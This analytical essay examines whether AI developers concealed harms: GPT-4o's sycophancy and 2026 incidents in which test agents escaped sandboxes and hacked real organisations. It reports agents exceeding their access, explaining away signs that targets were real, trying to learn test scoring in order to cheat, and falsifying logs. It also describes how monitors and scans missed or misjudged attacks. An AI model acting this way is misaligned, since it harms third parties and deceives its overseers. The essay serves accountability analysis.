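There is good evidence of repair. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas, and in October OpenAI improved how it recognised distress. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory worked with Common Sense Media to compare the two models, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate such conversations.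 It appeared in February 2026, the month OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Commercial pressure continued during the repair. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo is evidence that OpenAI had a motive to loosen the safeguards, but not that it did so. OpenAI could show whether it did by publishing the rate of harmful replies before and after it made ChatGPT friendlier.

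On this evidence, OpenAI made a bad decision in April 2025, admitted it quickly, and then took months to repair a wider problem that it had described too narrowly. The evidence does not establish that executives knew GPT-4o was feeding delusions and hid it, or that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, a claim reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. The training error described in May suggests an accident, though the states can reply that the company chose HH partly because people kept coming back to it.

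A test of GG for sycophancy or delusions, dated between May and July 2025, could change this conclusion. If the result was bad and reached executives, OpenAI knowingly left an incomplete reassurance in place, and the case for concealment would begin on that date. A good result would largely clear the company for those months. In its February post, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment while the facts emerge in court. That is fair, but OpenAI holds most of the documents that would settle the question.

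### Break-ins during security tests

AI developers test whether their models can hack by giving them puzzles in an environment meant to be closed. In 2026, agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) reached the internet during such tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. Nobody suggests that the developers wanted this. Whether they managed perceptions of the incidents depends on how soon they noticed and how fully they told others.

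| Tester | Who noticed first | When the tester disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, the company its agents attacked | 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic, on 24 July, in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Its own security team, on 28 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident, from January | Anthropic, in August, while gathering records for outside investigators | September |

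Meta also confirmed that its models had entered one real company's systems during tests, and Google confirmed that its models had entered three companies' systems, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 19 July an internal alert prompted OpenAI staff to investigate the agents' activity. They connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed this publicly the next day. This sequence makes it unlikely that the people handling the response had known earlier and kept quiet.

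OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) discloses that an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what that meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI now accepts that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

The first announcement, OpenAI (2026), did not mention the warning from May. Perhaps nobody who worked on the announcement had heard of the warning, since they had identified their own agents as the culprits only the day before. In late July OpenAI added that its models had also used a few accounts on other services, which made the incident look worse for the company. One would expect such additions from people still finding out what had happened.

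The evidence suggests that OpenAI failed to monitor the agents and to pass on a warning, then disclosed the break-in promptly. It does not support the charge that OpenAI hid the break-in. That could change if a message from late May had reached senior managers, or if the people who approved the July announcement had already read that message.

#### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and searched 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic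 judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to behave as their developer intends). It contrasted them with OpenAI's and expressed "cautious optimism", partly because its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real.

In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now called the behaviour misaligned because the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When its researchers restarted the newest model from earlier points in the same run, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

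The July account was probably not perception management. Anthropic had studied the incidents for less than a week, said that its understanding might change, and publicly corrected itself even though this did some harm to its reputation. But its uncertain claims all favoured the company, and it would have been more careful to give the facts in July and leave the comparison with OpenAI for later. The conclusion would be different if Anthropic's researchers had already rejected the favourable reading by 30 July. Dated drafts of the post, or the first results of the restarted runs, would show whether they had.

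#### The British case

AISI's tests provided a partial check on Anthropic's first explanation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access, so the mistake that Anthropic blamed in July could not explain what Mythos 5 did here. There may be other excuses, since some of AISI's tasks were misconfigured and seemed impossible to solve by permitted means, and AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 separate signs of a bad tendency.

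AISI also had reason to be embarrassed. Its staff noticed the activity three days after it began on 25 July, and AISI admits that it was slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. The evidence suggests that AISI promptly disclosed its own lapse, but doesn't show how often these models would behave this way elsewhere. Measuring that would take repeated runs on correctly configured tasks.

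### What voluntary disclosure leaves unchecked

A company that discloses a failure gives others a reason to look for the same thing, but the disclosure shows more candour if the company could have kept the failure quiet. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was tracing it, so OpenAI could expect someone to discover its role. Two of the organisations involved in Anthropic's incidents had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, which makes its disclosure better evidence of honesty than OpenAI's.

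Some people suspected the opposite motive. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the announcement reflected real worry or was marketing, and one of the firm's analysts joked that Anthropic was boasting of three victims to OpenAI's one. A story about a dangerously capable model can attract customers, but marketing is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's September assessment, which reported that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

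Disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders examine. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety research group, to investigate. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read about 1,300 unredacted transcripts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They also corrected OpenAI's initial report that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

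But OpenAI limited the three investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning from late May. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation was also out of scope, and the company could redact anything not yet public. The investigators therefore learned a lot about what the agents did but little about what managers knew, which is most relevant to concealment.

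The records were not fully reliable. Agents had falsified some logged actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious. There was also far too much material to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

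Anthropic's search had a similar weakness. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and the scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A scan that misses half of all incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the scan, so they were not an independent test of it. In a separate trial, one of Anthropic's monitors mistook a real attack for a simulation because of Mythos 5's reasoning. Outside investigators could measure the scan's reliability by hiding altered transcripts among the real ones and counting how many it finds.

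METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one with OpenAI. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and allows staff to share confidential information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents defied users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR's staff could not query the main model at OpenAI.

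Governments can seek information that a company doesn't volunteer. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests, so the Commission may first have to establish that it has the power to ask. The states' lawsuits against OpenAI could also produce internal records through discovery. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows that the suits concern both the agents and ChatGPT's effects on users, so the records could cover both cases.

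### Combining evidence without counting it twice

Investigators often have several weak signs of concealment and no decisive document. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely concealment seemed, compared with an innocent explanation, before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing that evidence if the company was concealing the harm, divided by the chance of seeing it if the company was merely uncertain or slow. The evidence raises the odds of concealment if this ratio is above 1 and lowers them if it is below 1.

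Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%, and then learns three things about a developer.

| Evidence (invented figures) | Chance if concealing | Chance if uncertain or slow | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stopped publishing a yearly safety figure | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| An executive received a memo about the harm before denying it | 40% | 5% | 8 |
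| It later published a measurement showing that the harm had fallen | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

The combined ratio is 1.5 × 8 × 0.5 = 6. The posterior odds are 1/4 × 6 = 1.5, or 3 to 2, which is a probability of 60%. Without the memo, the probability would be about 16%, slightly lower than at the start. Most of the effort should therefore go into checking whether the memo is genuine and whether the executive read it.

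Someone who began at 5% would end at only 24% with the same evidence. People who disagree about a company may therefore agree about every document and differ only in how much they trusted the company beforehand. The percentages in the table are guesses, so it is wise to repeat the calculation with less extreme ones. If the memo's ratio is 3 instead of 8, the first investigator ends at 36%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, both assuming that the company was concealing the harm and assuming that it was not. News reports often aren't independent. Suppose that a leaked memo has a likelihood ratio of 3 and that five outlets write about it. Counting the leak once raises the probability of concealment from 20% to 43%, but counting it five times gives a ratio of 3⁵ = 243 and a probability of 98%. The second figure is wrong because, once the first outlet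 had published, the other four would have picked up the story whether or not the company was hiding anything. Each of their articles has a ratio close to 1, unless its reporter found another source or checked the memo independently.

Several websites carry all or part of the New York Times investigation of GPT-4o, but these copies are all one source. The four employees who described the A/B test to the Times and the three who described the Slack channel may include some of the same people. OpenAI's admission that testers felt uneasy adds more evidence than another reprint would, because the company made it against its own interest.

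In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's report and the outside investigation both rely on OpenAI's logs, and OpenAI used the investigators' findings in its own report. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than a match between either one and records from Hugging Face's own systems.
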